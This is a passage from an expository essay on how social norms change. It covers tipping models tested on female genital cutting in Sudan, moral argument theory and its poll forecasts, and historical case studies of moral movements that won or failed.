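If the cost c is half the benefit b, this threshold is 75%, and slightly more than a quarter of families would have to stop together to tip the custom. If families came to think the cost was 80% of the benefit, slightly more than a tenth would be enough. In either case, a group of intermarrying families should end up with a cutting rate near zero or near 100%.

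The researchers tested this prediction in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira. To avoid relying on parents' reports, they looked for traces of henna, which by local custom is put on a girl's feet when she is cut and stays on her toenails for several weeks. Families usually have girls cut in the summer before they start school, if not earlier. Photographers took pictures of the feet of about 2,300 girls starting school, and doctors asked the girls whether and when they had been "purified", the local term.

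One community had a cutting rate of 100%, and the other 44 had rates between 0% and 100%. When the researchers ranked the communities by rate, they found no gap separating those that cut from those that did not. A statistical comparison also strongly favoured a model in which every community had its own rate over one with two types of community. This is weaker evidence than the missing gap, because the model with two types allowed only two exact rates.

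A community could still contain two separate marriage markets, one for families that cut their daughters and one for families that do not. Efferson and colleagues showed that such a mixture would not be stable in an extended version of their model. They also gave 2,260 adults an implicit association test, which measures how readily people link cut and uncut girls with positive or negative words. Two opposed norms should have produced two clusters of scores, wherever the boundaries between the marriage markets lay, but the scores formed a single cluster around the middle. Even so, communities with more favourable attitudes to uncut girls tended to have lower cutting rates.

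The study would have counted girls as uncut if their families waited until after they had started school to cut them, which could blur a real gap. Some communities may also have been changing at the time, although it would be surprising if nearly all of them were. In every community, some adults said their family would refuse a marriage because of the other family's practice, so coordination evidently mattered to some people. Still, the data count against the idea that whole communities are trapped in a custom they would all drop together.

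They also cast doubt on how much a public declaration achieves. Sonja Vogt, one of the researchers, said in the University of Zurich's account of the study that a declaration might have little effect on families with private reasons for cutting. The families who pledge to stop may be those already inclined to. But the study did not evaluate any programme, as Charles Efferson told the journalist Rasha Dewedar, so it does not show that the pledges in Senegal failed.

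Later work has not ruled out either side. Cutting remains common in some communities where support for it has reportedly declined, as one would expect if families were afraid to stop alone. Wander and Shell-Duncan (2020), in *Social norm coordination and readiness to change female genital cutting*, describe the coordination account more broadly, saying that it holds that the custom persists because uncut women face serious social disadvantages. These could arise in friendships and households as well as in marriage. On the other side, *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* cites models of harmful customs, published by Efferson and colleagues in 2020, in which differences between people's thresholds affected tipping more than the shape of the social network or the choice of intervention did.

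### When a norm can tip

These cases suggest that a norm can tip only if people's choices depend on one another. Some families may cut their daughters because they believe their religion requires it or that it makes a girl feminine. They will continue no matter how many of their neighbours stop. A minority can still persuade these families to stop, but only by changing their beliefs about cutting itself.

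Even when choices do depend on one another, people's preferences may vary too widely for the norm to tip. Suppose that 20% of families in a community will give up a custom whatever others do, and 30% will never give it up. The other 50% will stop once enough others have, with thresholds spread evenly between zero and 100% of the community. If a share r has stopped, the share willing to stop is 0.2 + 0.5r, so the community settles at 40%. If a campaign then persuades a third of the families who would never have stopped, 10% of the community, to stop unconditionally, the share willing to stop becomes 0.3 + 0.5r and the community settles at 60%. Each family the campaign persuades leads one more to stop, but 40% of families still keep the custom.

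Such a community would look much like those in Gezira, where families that cut their daughters live next door to families that do not. The Sudanese data are therefore stronger evidence against a trap that holds every family to the same practice than against influence between neighbours.

People must also be able to see what others are doing. Mackie contrasts infibulation with tribal scars on the face, which were going out of fashion among westernised young people in the Sudanese capital. Unlike a face without scars, a family's decision to stop cutting is invisible to its neighbours. He thought that public pledges, which reveal such decisions if people believe them, might therefore matter even more in Africa than they had in China.

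Finally, a norm is easier to tip if giving it up does not feel like leaving the group. Some campaigns against cutting offer an alternative rite of passage, so families can still mark their daughters' entry into adult society. Ehret and colleagues found little evidence on whether such substitutes work, though they cite a field experiment in Malawi in which substitute practices reduced early marriage and teenage pregnancy.

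None of these conditions favours the better norm. Mackie reports that Egyptian Copts who moved to Sudanese cities took up infibulation, while Nubians who practised infibulation changed to a less severe form when they began to mix with Egyptians. Both groups adopted the custom of the people around them, although the Copts' new custom was more harmful to their daughters than the old one.

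## Moral arguments and long-run opinion change

Where a norm cannot tip, a minority has to win people over by argument, and some positions are easier to argue for than others. Eriksson and Strimling (2015), in *Group differences in broadness of values may drive dynamics of public opinion*, proposed that this difference can slowly move a whole society's opinions in one direction. They and their colleagues have since developed the idea into moral argument theory. If they are right, the observer of the two five-per-cent groups can measure how easy each group's position is to argue for, as well as its size and commitment.

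### How arguments could move a society

The theory assumes that people hear moral arguments from one another and from the media, and occasionally change their minds as a result. Even if most moral opinions come from upbringing or intuition, a small, steady flow of converts is enough to move average opinion over decades.

On this theory, whether an argument works depends on the listener's values. *Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) takes its list of values from moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into a few kinds. Nearly everyone accepts arguments from harm, fairness and liberty, for example that a practice is cruel or denies someone a right. Arguments from loyalty, authority and purity, for example that a practice breaks with tradition or offends God, matter mainly to conservatives. "Liberal" and "conservative" here describe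 what people find morally relevant, and party membership is only a rough guide to that.

The theory also assumes that the arguments people can use depend on the position they are defending. Supporters of same-sex marriage typically appeal to fairness and liberty, and opponents to purity and authority. The position that is easier to defend on grounds of harm, fairness and liberty has the argument advantage.

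Liberals will then switch to the advantaged side more often than they leave it, because they ignore many of the other side's arguments. Conservatives find both sides' arguments relevant, so at first they have no reason to move either way. But as liberals switch, conservatives hear the advantaged view more often and start to adopt it too. The advantaged view should therefore gain in both groups, and gain faster the larger its advantage.

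Strimling and colleagues call the average opinion in a society its moral norm. In Bicchieri's terms, these opinions are private attitudes, which can shift long before anyone expects their neighbours to behave differently.

### Two versions of the calculation

A simplified calculation shows the effect on liberals. Suppose that 80% of the arguments for position A and 40% of those for position B are of the widely accepted kind, and that a group heeds only that kind. Suppose also that its members hear both sides equally often. If a share x of the group favours A, the flow of people towards A is proportional to 0.8(1 − x) and the flow away from it to 0.4x. Opinion settles where the two are equal:

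0.8(1 − x) = 0.4x, so x = 2/3.

In the published model, people meet at random, so they hear each view as often as others hold it. Let l be the share of liberals who hold the advantaged view, c the share of conservatives who do, and q the share of liberals in the population. The share of everyone who holds the view is m = ql + (1 − q)c, and at each step

change in l = ds[(1 − l)m − (1 − a)l(1 − m)]

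change in c = ds(m − c).

Here d is the chance that a person hears an argument, s is the chance that an argument for the advantaged view converts an opponent, and a is the size of the advantage, up to a maximum of 1. In the example a is 0.5, because an argument for B is half as likely to work on the group as an argument for A. If everyone belongs to this group, q is 1 and the first equation becomes

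change in l = 0.5ds × l(1 − l).

This is positive for any share between zero and 100%, so everyone eventually adopts A. When two-thirds of people support A, people hear it defended twice as often as B, and its share keeps rising.

Opinion would stop at two thirds only if something kept the debate balanced, such as a broadcaster that always gave both sides equal time. Conservatives would then settle at one half, whatever liberals did. The prediction that both camps move together therefore depends on people hearing popular views more often than unpopular ones.

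In the published equations, any view with an advantage eventually grows, however few people hold it, provided that the population includes some liberals and is large enough for chance not to matter. Such a view needs no critical mass, whereas in the learning model of conventions a committed minority of 20% made almost no headway. The equations include no penalty for disagreeing with the majority, so early converts have no reason to return to their old view.

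### Measuring the advantage

To measure an issue's argument advantage, the researchers ask people a yes-or-no moral question, such as whether they favour the death penalty for murder. Each participant ticks the general arguments that justify her answer, then those she would expect an opponent to choose. *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2022) counts four kinds of argument as widely accepted: harm, violence, fairness and liberty. If a participant ticks harm and fairness for "yes" but only liberty for "no", her score for "yes" is 2/4 − 1/4, or 0.25. The argument advantage is the average score over all participants and can range from −1 to 1. On 27 issues from a long-running American election survey, it ranged from −0.24 to 0.28.

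Scores from liberals and conservatives on those 27 issues correlated at 0.92, which suggests that people were not simply crediting their own side with the better arguments. Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues (2021), in *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions*, had 568 Americans judge 98 questions. Men and women, young and old, and people with more and less education largely agreed on which arguments applied. So did samples from the United States, Britain, Israel and Brazil, though Vartanova and colleagues left open whether the agreement extends to other cultures.

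In 2025 Strimling and colleagues found almost perfect agreement between Americans and Greeks. But the Greek participants came from an online research panel and had to pass an English vocabulary test, so they may have had more in common with the Americans than most Greeks do.

### Tests against past polls

In 2019 Strimling and three colleagues compared the measure with 44 years of American polls on 74 moral issues. Their version counted only harm and fairness as widely accepted concerns. According to Stockholm University, the positions most strongly connected to those two concerns gained ground fastest. Positions that rested on loyalty, authority or purity sometimes gained for a while but lost support over time across the political spectrum. Eriksson and colleagues note that the measure also predicted very accurately which positions were more popular among liberals than among conservatives.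 *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* (Eriksson, Vartanova and colleagues, 2023) reports a correlation of 0.79, across 35 policies, between a policy's argument advantage and the trend in its support.

Opinion on some of the issues moved slowly. The 2019 researchers, quoted in Nautilus magazine, named abortion rights, affirmative action and suicide as issues on which considerations of harm and fairness are much less clear-cut. Strimling said the same of euthanasia and pornography. The theory predicts slow change where the advantage is small, so these cases do not count against it, but cases where opinion moves away from the side with the advantage do.

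The global study of 2025 contains several of these. It covered 33 survey items in 94 societies, with data going back to the 1980s. In a planned analysis, the correlation between argument advantage and change was 0.87 for ten items from one family of surveys and 0.54 for fifteen from another. Using all the data, it was 0.63. These are some of the items:

| Opinion | Argument advantage | Change per decade (log odds) |
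|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality can be justified | 0.57 | +0.64 |
| Divorce can be justified | 0.44 | +0.36 |
| Taking soft drugs can be justified | 0.23 | +0.53 |
| Keeping money one has found can be justified | 0.00 | +0.34 |
| Adultery can be justified | 0.07 | −0.25 |
| Parents beating children can be justified | −0.28 | +0.14 |
| Legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens | 0.47 | −0.24 |

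(A change of +0.64 means that the ratio of supporters to opponents almost doubled in ten years.)

Strimling and colleagues identify immigrants' rights as a clear failure of their theory's predictions. They suggest that as the number of migrants has grown, people have become more worried about the economic and social consequences, a change that a theory about fixed arguments leaves out. This explanation is reasonable, but circumstances can change on any issue, and a forecaster would need to know in advance on which issues they will.

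In the published figures, the theory also fits some subjects much better than others. For the 16 of the 33 items that concern sex, marriage, gender roles or abortion, the same calculation gives a correlation of about 0.9. For the other 17, which range from lying to protest marches, it is about 0.1, or 0.3 without immigrants' rights. This split was made after the fact, and a few of the 17 have data from only 16 countries. Still, the global result seems to come mostly from the decline of traditional sexual and family morality, and several of those 16 items duplicate each other.

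### Forecasts of later polls

In the 2019 study, the researchers measured the arguments after most of the change had happened. People may learn to defend a view in terms of rights because it is already winning, in which case its argument advantage would be a result of its success. Nobody has directly tested whether argument advantages stay the same over time. Forecasts of polls that have not yet taken place avoid part of this problem, because future opinion cannot have shaped the measure.

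Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, made such forecasts for 102 issues. From past polls, they estimated that a view's log odds rise each year by 0.24 times its argument advantage. The next General Social Survey, the American poll they used, covered 60 of the issues. They compared their forecasts with two simpler ones, that opinion would stay the same and that past trends would continue. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in percentage points, both for these forecasts and for a trial run on older polls.

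| Period and issues | Argument advantage | No change | Past trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2018, 63 issues (trial run) | 4.5 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| To 2021, all 60 issues | 5.4 | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| To 2021, without 14 issues tied to events | 4.0 | 4.6 | 4.3 |

The forecasts beat a forecast of no change, which was the test the researchers had set in advance, but only by about a third of a percentage point. They did no better than extending past trends, though they got the direction of change right for 68% of the issues, against 60% for the trends.

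Opinion in this period was hard to forecast. The pandemic forced the survey online, and its response rate fell from 60% to 17%. The murder of George Floyd and the attack on the Capitol probably shifted opinion on race, the police and free speech for extremists. Without the 14 issues connected with these events, the forecasts were right about direction 76% of the time and beat both alternatives. But the researchers had not planned this exclusion, and a forecaster could not have known in advance which issues to exclude.

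Outside sexual morality, the forecasts did better for the United States than for the world as a whole. They also beat the assumption of no change on welfare, marijuana, capital punishment and the spanking of children. The published predictions run to 2030. The theory's advantage over simpler methods should grow with time if arguments push opinion steadily while events affect it only temporarily.

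Under the researchers' formula, a view that now has 5% support would reach half the population in about 49 years if it had an argument advantage of 0.25, which is near the top of the range in the election survey. With an advantage of 0.10 it would take about 120 years, and with none it would stay at 5%. These projections extend far beyond the few years over which anyone has tested the formula, but they show how two equally small groups could diverge even if neither changed its behaviour.

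### Whether the arguments persuade

The polls cannot show that an argument changed anyone's mind. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, tested the effect of arguments in an experiment with 375 Americans. Participants reported their values and took positions on nine issues, including military spending, health care and same-sex marriage. They then read short arguments that appealed either to care and fairness or to loyalty, authority and purity. Arguments from care and fairness moved both liberals and conservatives, while the others moved only conservatives. The Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate* reports that participants' values mattered more than their political affiliation.

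This supports the assumption the theory most depends on, though an opinion that changes right after someone reads a paragraph may change back within a week. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that earlier experiments gave mixed results. Some negative results would not weaken the theory much. If appeals to loyalty and purity failed to persuade even conservatives, for instance, the advantaged side would gain support faster. The theory would be seriously weakened if arguments from harm and fairness did not persuade conservatives.

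Eriksson and colleagues looked for evidence of persuasion in everyday life. In two American surveys, liberals who often discussed politics held more liberal moral views than liberals who seldom did, especially on issues with a large argument advantage. Conservatives' views differed little with how often they discussed politics. This counts against the explanation that politically engaged people simply know their own side's positions better, because conservatives who often discussed politics would then have been more conservative. The surveys do not show whether the discussion or the opinions came first.

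### A change in values instead of arguments

Most of the evidence comes from the United States, and nearly all of it from decades in which moral opinion was becoming more liberal. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart attributed that shift to prosperity. In his account, people who grow up secure worry less about stability and care more about self-expression and individual rights. Positions that appeal to liberty and fairness would then gain support because more people hold those values, even if no one persuaded anyone. The argument advantage would still correlate with the trends, and forecasts based on it would still work.

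Strimling and colleagues reply that, as far as they know, no rival theory has predicted how fast opinion will change issue by issue. But combining their measure with Inglehart's explanation would give much the same predictions. A long period of insecurity would help to distinguish the two explanations, because positions based on authority and loyalty should recover if values drive the change, but keep losing ground, perhaps more slowly, if arguments do. According to Mälardalen University's *Mathematical models show that we are moving towards a more liberal world*, the drift has been similar in liberal and conservative groups, which fits either explanation.

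The theory also depends on people discussing the question, and Strimling told Nautilus that effective arguments are not enough without such discussion. For this reason, the planned analysis in the global study left out societies with little press freedom. Adding them back hardly changed the estimates for the issues that appear in both analyses, but those estimates pool many countries, so they are weak evidence about any one censored society. Discussion can also be rare for reasons other than censorship. Many of the men in the Saudi study, for example, seldom discussed women's work.

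### Disputed victims and unsound arguments

People who agree that harm is wrong may disagree about who can be harmed. *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, by Womick, Kubin and colleagues, reports twelve studies in which liberals and conservatives made different assumptions about who is especially vulnerable to mistreatment. These assumptions usually explained the link between ideology and moral judgment better than moral foundations did. In the abortion debate, one side sees harm to a pregnant woman and the other sees harm to an unborn child. PsyPost's *New research shows people shift moral arguments to fit their stance* describes studies that found a similar pattern for sex work. Supporters and opponents of decriminalization both said that harm was very important to their position, but people's general concern about harm did not predict which side they took.

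Eriksson and Strimling's method can handle this kind of dispute. If participants tick harm for both sides, the ticks cancel out and the theory predicts slow change, which is roughly what has happened with abortion. The method works less well when a society is starting to recognize a new victim. Someone who has never thought that hens can suffer in a way that matters morally will not tick "someone is cruel" as an argument against cages. If most participants are like her, the measure will give opponents of cages little or no advantage, even if most people would find the argument compelling once they accepted its premise. Many moral minorities are trying to get such a premise accepted, so the measure may be least reliable when those minorities are small.

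An argument can also be persuasive without being sound. Participants tick the kinds of argument that people could use, and nobody checks whether the claims are true. A campaign against a safe vaccine can appeal to harm to children and to parents' freedom of choice, and both would count toward its score on the measure.

Even if all the factual claims were true, an argument advantage would count in favour of a view only on certain moral assumptions. Someone who thinks that only harm, fairness and liberty matter could treat it as some evidence for the view, but someone who also values loyalty and reverence could reply that the advantaged side wins partly because much of the audience ignores good arguments against it.

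## Moral vanguards that won and that failed

Historians know the outcomes of many past movements, so we can ask what an observer could have noticed about them in their early years. The relevant movements are moral vanguards, minorities that hold and act on a moral view before it is widely accepted and try to make it general.

A committed minority, by contrast, may want anything. The confederates in Centola's experiment were fully committed to the name "Mary" but had no moral view about it. Monks who keep a strict rule are committed to a moral view, but they are not a vanguard unless they want everyone else to keep the rule too.

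The legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term "norm entrepreneur" in 1996 for someone who tries to change a social norm. Two years later the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink applied it to international politics. In their account, norm entrepreneurs use an organization's information and expertise to persuade governments to adopt a norm. If enough governments adopt it, others follow in a "norm cascade", and eventually officials take the norm for granted. A tobacco company can do this work as well as a church can. Most vanguards include some people who are good at it and many who are not.

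In *What Is to Be Done?* (1902), Lenin argued that workers left to themselves would demand only better pay and conditions, so a disciplined vanguard party of revolutionaries had to bring them socialism from outside. The party based its authority on Marx's theory of history, which claimed to show where society was heading. In the party's view, workers who disagreed had not yet understood their own interests. A moral vanguard, as defined here, by contrast claims that something is right. It need not claim to know that it will win, and many moral vanguards do not win.

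### Avant-gardes and experiments in living

In *Global justice and avant-garde political agency* (2012), the political theorist Lea Ypi gives vanguards a central role in political progress without claiming to know where history leads. Her avant-garde are politically active people who suffer from the injustices of their time and set out to end them. Koukouzelis (2014) explains that she compares them to scientists and artists, who use existing knowledge and techniques to try something new. The avant-garde learns from trial, failure and success, and works with theorists who put its complaint into general terms.

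Ypi proposes three tests for such a theory. It must explain why people are resisting present arrangements, resolve the conflict while keeping what was plausible in the older view, and offer guidance on the new conflicts that follow. The case for women's suffrage does well on all three. It explained why women resented laws they had no part in making, kept the principle that governments need the consent of the governed, and gave some guidance on later disputes over property and public office.

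The philosopher Mathias Risse, in his review of *Global Justice and Avant-Garde Political Agency*, doubts that these tests escape a bias towards the status quo, since they start from existing practices. He adds that some historians would give less credit to avant-gardes and more to large-scale social change. Other critics asked how anyone could identify an avant-garde without arguing in a circle, and Ypi replied to them in *The owl of minerva only flies at dusk, but to where?* (2013). Circularity is a serious worry for a forecaster, because if a group counts as an avant-garde only because a theorist already accepts its cause, the label adds nothing to the theorist's opinion.

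Most people believe that the world learned something when it turned against slavery, but they judge this by their current moral views, which are a product of that change. To avoid this circularity, the American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, proposes judging how the norms changed. If people changed their norms by correcting a bias or by trying a new way of living and seeing how it went, there is some reason to think the new norm is better.

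Anderson (2015) holds that appeals to principles such as the Golden Rule largely failed against slavery in the United States, because racism and inequality distorted how white people applied them. In her view, contact with evidence did help, including the conduct and testimony of the people subject to that bias. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) treats the abolition of slavery in different societies as a set of experiments in free labour, and stresses that freed people contested what the experiments were meant to show. In Jamaica, for example, sugar exports fell after emancipation, partly because many freed people preferred to farm for themselves. Planters saw this as a failed experiment, but the people who had left the plantations had no reason to agree.

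An observer can apply part of Anderson's test early, by checking whether the people a practice affects are taking part in the argument and by looking at small trials. But the most informative trials usually come after a movement has won somewhere. And the test's results are evidence about whether a movement is right, which may have little to do with whether it will win.

### Three causes that won

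In 1688 four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a protest against slavery that appealed to the Golden Rule, and sent it to their fellow Quakers. Each meeting that received it passed it to a higher one, until the highest declined to give a judgment. Quakers were a small sect, and some leading Quakers in Pennsylvania owned slaves. In 1738 the sect disowned Benjamin Lay, a glove-maker turned hermit who had spattered a meeting with red juice to represent the blood of the enslaved.

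Few people elsewhere were interested. According to the Open University, moral and political philosophers mostly took slavery for granted, apart from isolated critics such as Jean Bodin in the 1570s, until John Woolman and other Quakers developed an organized critique in the mid-eighteenth century. The Philadelphia Quakers forbade their members to own slaves in 1776, 88 years after the Germantown protest. The Atlantic slave trade had grown enormously in the meantime. An observer in 1750 who relied on numbers, growth or economic trends would have expected the abolitionists to fail.

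The campaign for women's suffrage in the United States began more visibly, with a convention at Seneca Falls, New York, in July 1848. About 300 people attended, and 100 of them signed a declaration modelled on the Declaration of Independence. The demand for the vote was the only resolution that did not pass unanimously, because even some organizers thought it would make them look ridiculous. Newspapers did ridicule them, and some signers withdrew their names.

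By 1896 women could vote in four western states, but no other state joined them for the next fourteen years. Opponents said that politics would damage the family and that women did not want the vote, and they had evidence for the second claim. In 1895 Massachusetts let women take part in a non-binding referendum on whether women should vote in local elections. Fewer than one in twenty of those eligible turned out, though nearly all who did voted in favour. Opponents had urged women to stay at home, so the low turnout is hard to interpret. A forecaster in 1909 could reasonably have concluded that the movement had reached its limit, but in 1920 the Nineteenth Amendment barred every state from denying the vote on account of sex.

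Gay rights campaigners in the 1950s had to work partly in secret, because every American state criminalized gay sex and psychiatrists classified homosexuality as a mental disorder. Members of the Mattachine Society, which a few men founded in Los Angeles in 1950, often used false names. Ten activists picketed the White House in April 1965. Opponents called gay people sinful, sick and a danger to children, while the campaigners appealed to liberty and equal citizenship. Gay people also lived in every region and belonged to every class and party, and many later came out to relatives who already loved them, which gave the campaign an advantage nobody could have measured at the time.

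Polls on same-sex marriage record the later part of this change. The polling company Gallup first asked about it in 1996, when 27% of Americans were in favour. As Gallup's *Record Party Divide 10 Years After Same-Sex Marriage Ruling* (2025) recounts, support first reached a majority in 2011, four years before the Supreme Court made same-sex marriage a national right, and it peaked at 71% in 2022 and 2023. It has since fallen, as Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) shows:

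| Year | All adults | Republicans | Independents | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 71% | 55% | 73% | 87% |
| 2025 | 68% | 41% | 76% | 88% |
| 2026 | 65% | 37% | 67% | 87% |

Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux (2026), reporting for the Associated Press, describe this as a flattening after two decades of growth, with a continuing decline among Republicans. Until 2025, Republicans accounted for all of the fall. In the past year, the figure fell nine points among independents and four among Republicans, but a nine-point drop in one subgroup of one poll may be partly chance.

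The decline in Republican support does not fit well with the theory that views with an argument advantage gain ground among liberals and conservatives alike. It fits better with the experiments in which partisans refused to adopt the other side's symbol, and Gallup notes that it has coincided with conservative leaders' campaign against diversity programmes. Part of the decline may also reflect a change in who calls themselves Republican. In an older Gallup series, the share of Americans who thought gay relations should be legal fell from 45% in 1982 to about a third in the later 1980s, during the AIDS epidemic, and then recovered. Nobody can yet tell whether the present decline will also reverse.

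### Three causes that did not

By most early signs, temperance was the most promising reform of the nineteenth century. The American Temperance Society, founded in Boston in 1826, claimed more than a million members within ten years, in a country of about 15 million people. Ministers, doctors and employers spoke in favor of temperance, as did many women, who described husbands drinking their wages and beating their families. The movement also reduced drinking. Historians estimate that the average American over 15 drank about seven gallons of pure alcohol a year in 1830 and less than half as much by the early 1840s.

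Maine banned the sale of alcohol in 1851. About a dozen states followed within a few years, but most soon abandoned their bans. The temperance movement rebuilt and in 1919 won a constitutional amendment for national prohibition, which 46 of the 48 states eventually ratified. The new income tax had made this possible by reducing the federal government's dependence on alcohol taxes. The country repealed the amendment in 1933, three years after Senator Morris Sheppard, who had helped to write it, said there was as much chance of repeal as of a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail.

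Drinkers had always argued that prohibition violated their liberty. By the end, some of its most effective opponents were women who said that bootlegging and contempt for the law endangered their children more than saloons had. Their organization claimed over a million members. The Depression also made the lost tax revenue harder to do without.

The temperance movement partly succeeded. It changed the habits of millions of people and, for a time, the law. For decades after the repeal of Prohibition, Americans drank less than they had before the First World War. But the movement's supporters wanted everyone to believe that drinking is wrong, and only a small minority believes that today.

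In the 1970s a few campaigners in western Europe and North America tried to abolish ages of consent. They presented this as the next step in sexual liberation after contraception, divorce and gay rights. In Britain the Paedophile Information Exchange, founded in 1974, had at most a few hundred members, but it affiliated with the country's main civil liberties group. In France, intellectuals including Jean-Paul Sartre, Simone de Beauvoir and Michel Foucault signed open letters in 1977 attacking the law on sex with minors.

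The campaigners appealed to children's freedom, while their opponents argued that an adult's power over a child makes consent meaningless and that the children come to serious harm. Feminists were then documenting abuse within families, and over the following years many adults described being abused as children. The British group dissolved in 1984, and gay organizations expelled the groups that had joined them. France, where the intellectuals had signed their letters, tightened its law on sex with children in 2021.

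This case shows the danger of judging a cause by its pedigree or by the outrage it provokes. Opponents called the campaigners against ages of consent perverts and a danger to children, as they had called gay people, but they were right only about the campaigners. Anderson's questions distinguish the two causes much better. Gay people spoke for themselves about their own lives, whereas the campaigners were adults who claimed to speak for children and would have benefited from the change.

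Esperanto, which the Warsaw eye doctor Ludwik Zamenhof published in 1887, failed for a different reason. Zamenhof had grown up among hostile language communities and hoped that a neutral second language would let people meet as equals. He understood that hardly anyone would learn it unless others did, so his first book contained a form on which readers could promise to learn Esperanto once ten million people had made the same promise. By 1889, about a thousand people had signed.

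Pledges of this kind later helped Chinese families to give up footbinding, but those families needed only enough others nearby for their children to marry. Esperanto had a morally attractive aim, but to work as a world language it needed speakers almost everywhere, which French and then English already had through trade and empire. An Esperanto congress in 1905 attracted 688 people, and the language survives today, with estimates of its speakers ranging from about a hundred thousand to two million.

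Official backing does not always help either. In 1906 President Theodore Roosevelt ordered the government printer to use 300 simplified English spellings, such as "thru". Congress objected, newspapers mocked him, and he withdrew the order within months.

### An undecided case

The British Vegetarian Society was founded in 1847, a year before the Seneca Falls convention on women's rights, but nobody yet knows whether vegetarianism will become a norm, as women's suffrage did, or remain a minority practice, like Esperanto. Its supporters have often expected it to spread. "The trend away from meat is not a passing fad," said Gregory Sams of the health food company Realeat in The Press' *Britons eating less meat* (1984). Realeat sold meatless burgers and commissioned yearly surveys from Gallup. The Independent's *8 million Britons eat their greens* reported one survey's estimate of three million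 British vegetarians, with the number growing by more than 5,000 a week.

At that rate, there would have been nine and a half million vegetarians after 25 years. But Full Fact's *How much meat do we eat?* reports that most research from the decade before its publication put them at 2% to 3% of the British population, which is at most about two million people.

Much of the apparent growth depended on who counted as a vegetarian. A minister told Parliament that a government survey had found that 2% of people were vegetarian and another 3% called themselves vegetarian but ate fish (Hansard, 1997). Realeat (1995) had announced a record 12% by also counting people who had stopped eating meat but did not call themselves vegetarian. Some vegetarians also lapse. A 1989 poll described in Faunalytics' *MORI Survey On Vegetarian Population* found that 3% of people in the United Kingdom were vegetarian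 and another 2% used to be.

American surveys differ on whether the share of vegetarians has risen or fallen. Gallup (2023) asks people whether they consider themselves vegetarian, and fewer say yes than in 1999. The Vegetarian Resource Group (2022), which promotes vegetarianism, has asked since 1994 which foods people never eat, and its figures have risen. Its latest poll, in *How many adult vegans and vegetarians are in the U.S.?* (2026), used a different list of answers. In university surveys described by The Hill, about 3% called themselves vegetarian or vegan in 2013, and 10% later called themselves vegetarian. The table gives the first and last figures in the longer series. The British figure for 1984 is calculated from the growth reported in Faunalytics' *Vegetarian Varieties, Conversions, Motives And Careers*.

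| Country | What the survey counted | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Vegetarians and vegans | 2.1% (1984) | 3.7% (1990) | Faunalytics |
| United States | People who call themselves vegetarian | 6% (1999) | 4% (2023) | Gallup |
| United States | People who call themselves vegan | 2% (2012) | 1% (2023) | Gallup |
| United States | People who never eat meat or fish | 0.3% to 1% (1994) | 5% (2026) | Vegetarian Resource Group |

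Each of the American changes is only a few percentage points, about as large as the errors that sampling and wording can produce. What people say about their diet is also unreliable. *The Aspirational Plate* (Hankins, 2026) reviewed 837 nationally representative sources from 58 countries over ten years. According to Plant Based News' *People Are More Likely To Say They're Vegan Than Be Vegan*, the review found that 3.24% of North Americans claim to be vegetarian but 0.75% eat that way, and that 1.65% of Europeans claim to be vegan but 1.01% are. Veganism grew slowly over the decade, mainly in Europe. In Britain, 3% of people told YouGov in December 2025 that they were vegan (Smith, 2025, *How many people intend to go vegan for January 2026?*). That is ten times the government's figure for 1997, though the questions differed.

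Greater support among young people does not guarantee that a minority view will become the norm. *Vegetarianism* (Buttriss, 1988) cites a British poll from 1986 in which 12.5% of women aged 16 to 24 were vegetarian or ate no meat, about twice the share in the whole population. An observer could have expected vegetarianism to spread through cohort replacement, as older generations died and younger ones with different habits took their place. Those women are now around sixty, and that change has not happened. In Gallup's American poll of 2023, vegetarians made up 4% of every age group. Support for same-sex marriage, by contrast, is still higher among younger adults.

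More people have cut down on meat than have given it up. The World Economic Forum (2022) cites YouGov data in which 10% of British adults ate no meat, though some of them ate fish, and 16% ate it only occasionally. Vegetarians may therefore have changed more minds than their own numbers suggest, although eating meat is still the norm. Their small numbers after 179 years don't prove that vegetarianism has failed, since antislavery took 145 years from the Germantown protest to the British act of emancipation in 1833.

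### What an early observer could have seen

The next table sets the seven causes side by side, using mainly what was visible in their first decades.

| Cause | Early size and growth | Main arguments | Who spoke for it | What opponents said | Material conditions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antislavery, from 1688 | Four signatories; slow growth inside a small sect | The Golden Rule | Quakers, on behalf of enslaved people | Slavery is lawful and trade needs it | Slave trade expanding | Won |
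| Women's suffrage, from 1848 | 100 signatories; a long stall before 1910 | Equal rights, consent of the governed | Women and some male allies | It will harm families, and women do not want it | More schooling and paid work for women | Won |
| Gay rights, from 1950 | Small, partly secret groups | Liberty, equal citizenship | Gay men and lesbians, often under false names | Sin, sickness, danger to children | Growing cities where gay people could meet | Won much; support now slipping |
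| Temperance, from 1826 | Over a million members in ten years | Harm to wives and children, health, religion | Ministers, doctors, employers, women | It attacks personal liberty | Government dependent on drink taxes until 1913 | Won prohibition, then lost it |
| Abolishing ages of consent, 1970s | A few hundred members, some famous allies | Children's freedom | Adults who stood to benefit | Children cannot consent and come to harm | States relaxing other sexual laws | Collapsed |
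| Esperanto, from 1887 | About a thousand names in two years | Equality between peoples, peace | Volunteers in many countries | It is artificial and nobody speaks it | Rival languages backed by trade and empire | Lasting fringe |
| Vegetarianism, from 1847 | A few per cent; no agreed trend | Cruelty to animals, health | People, on behalf of animals | Meat is natural and necessary | Cheap meat, improving substitutes | Undecided |

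An observer who relied on early size and growth would have been badly misled, since temperance had by far the best figures. The type of argument does not separate the causes that won from those that failed either, because every cause in the table appealed to harm, fairness or liberty, although temperance and the early Quakers also drew on religion.

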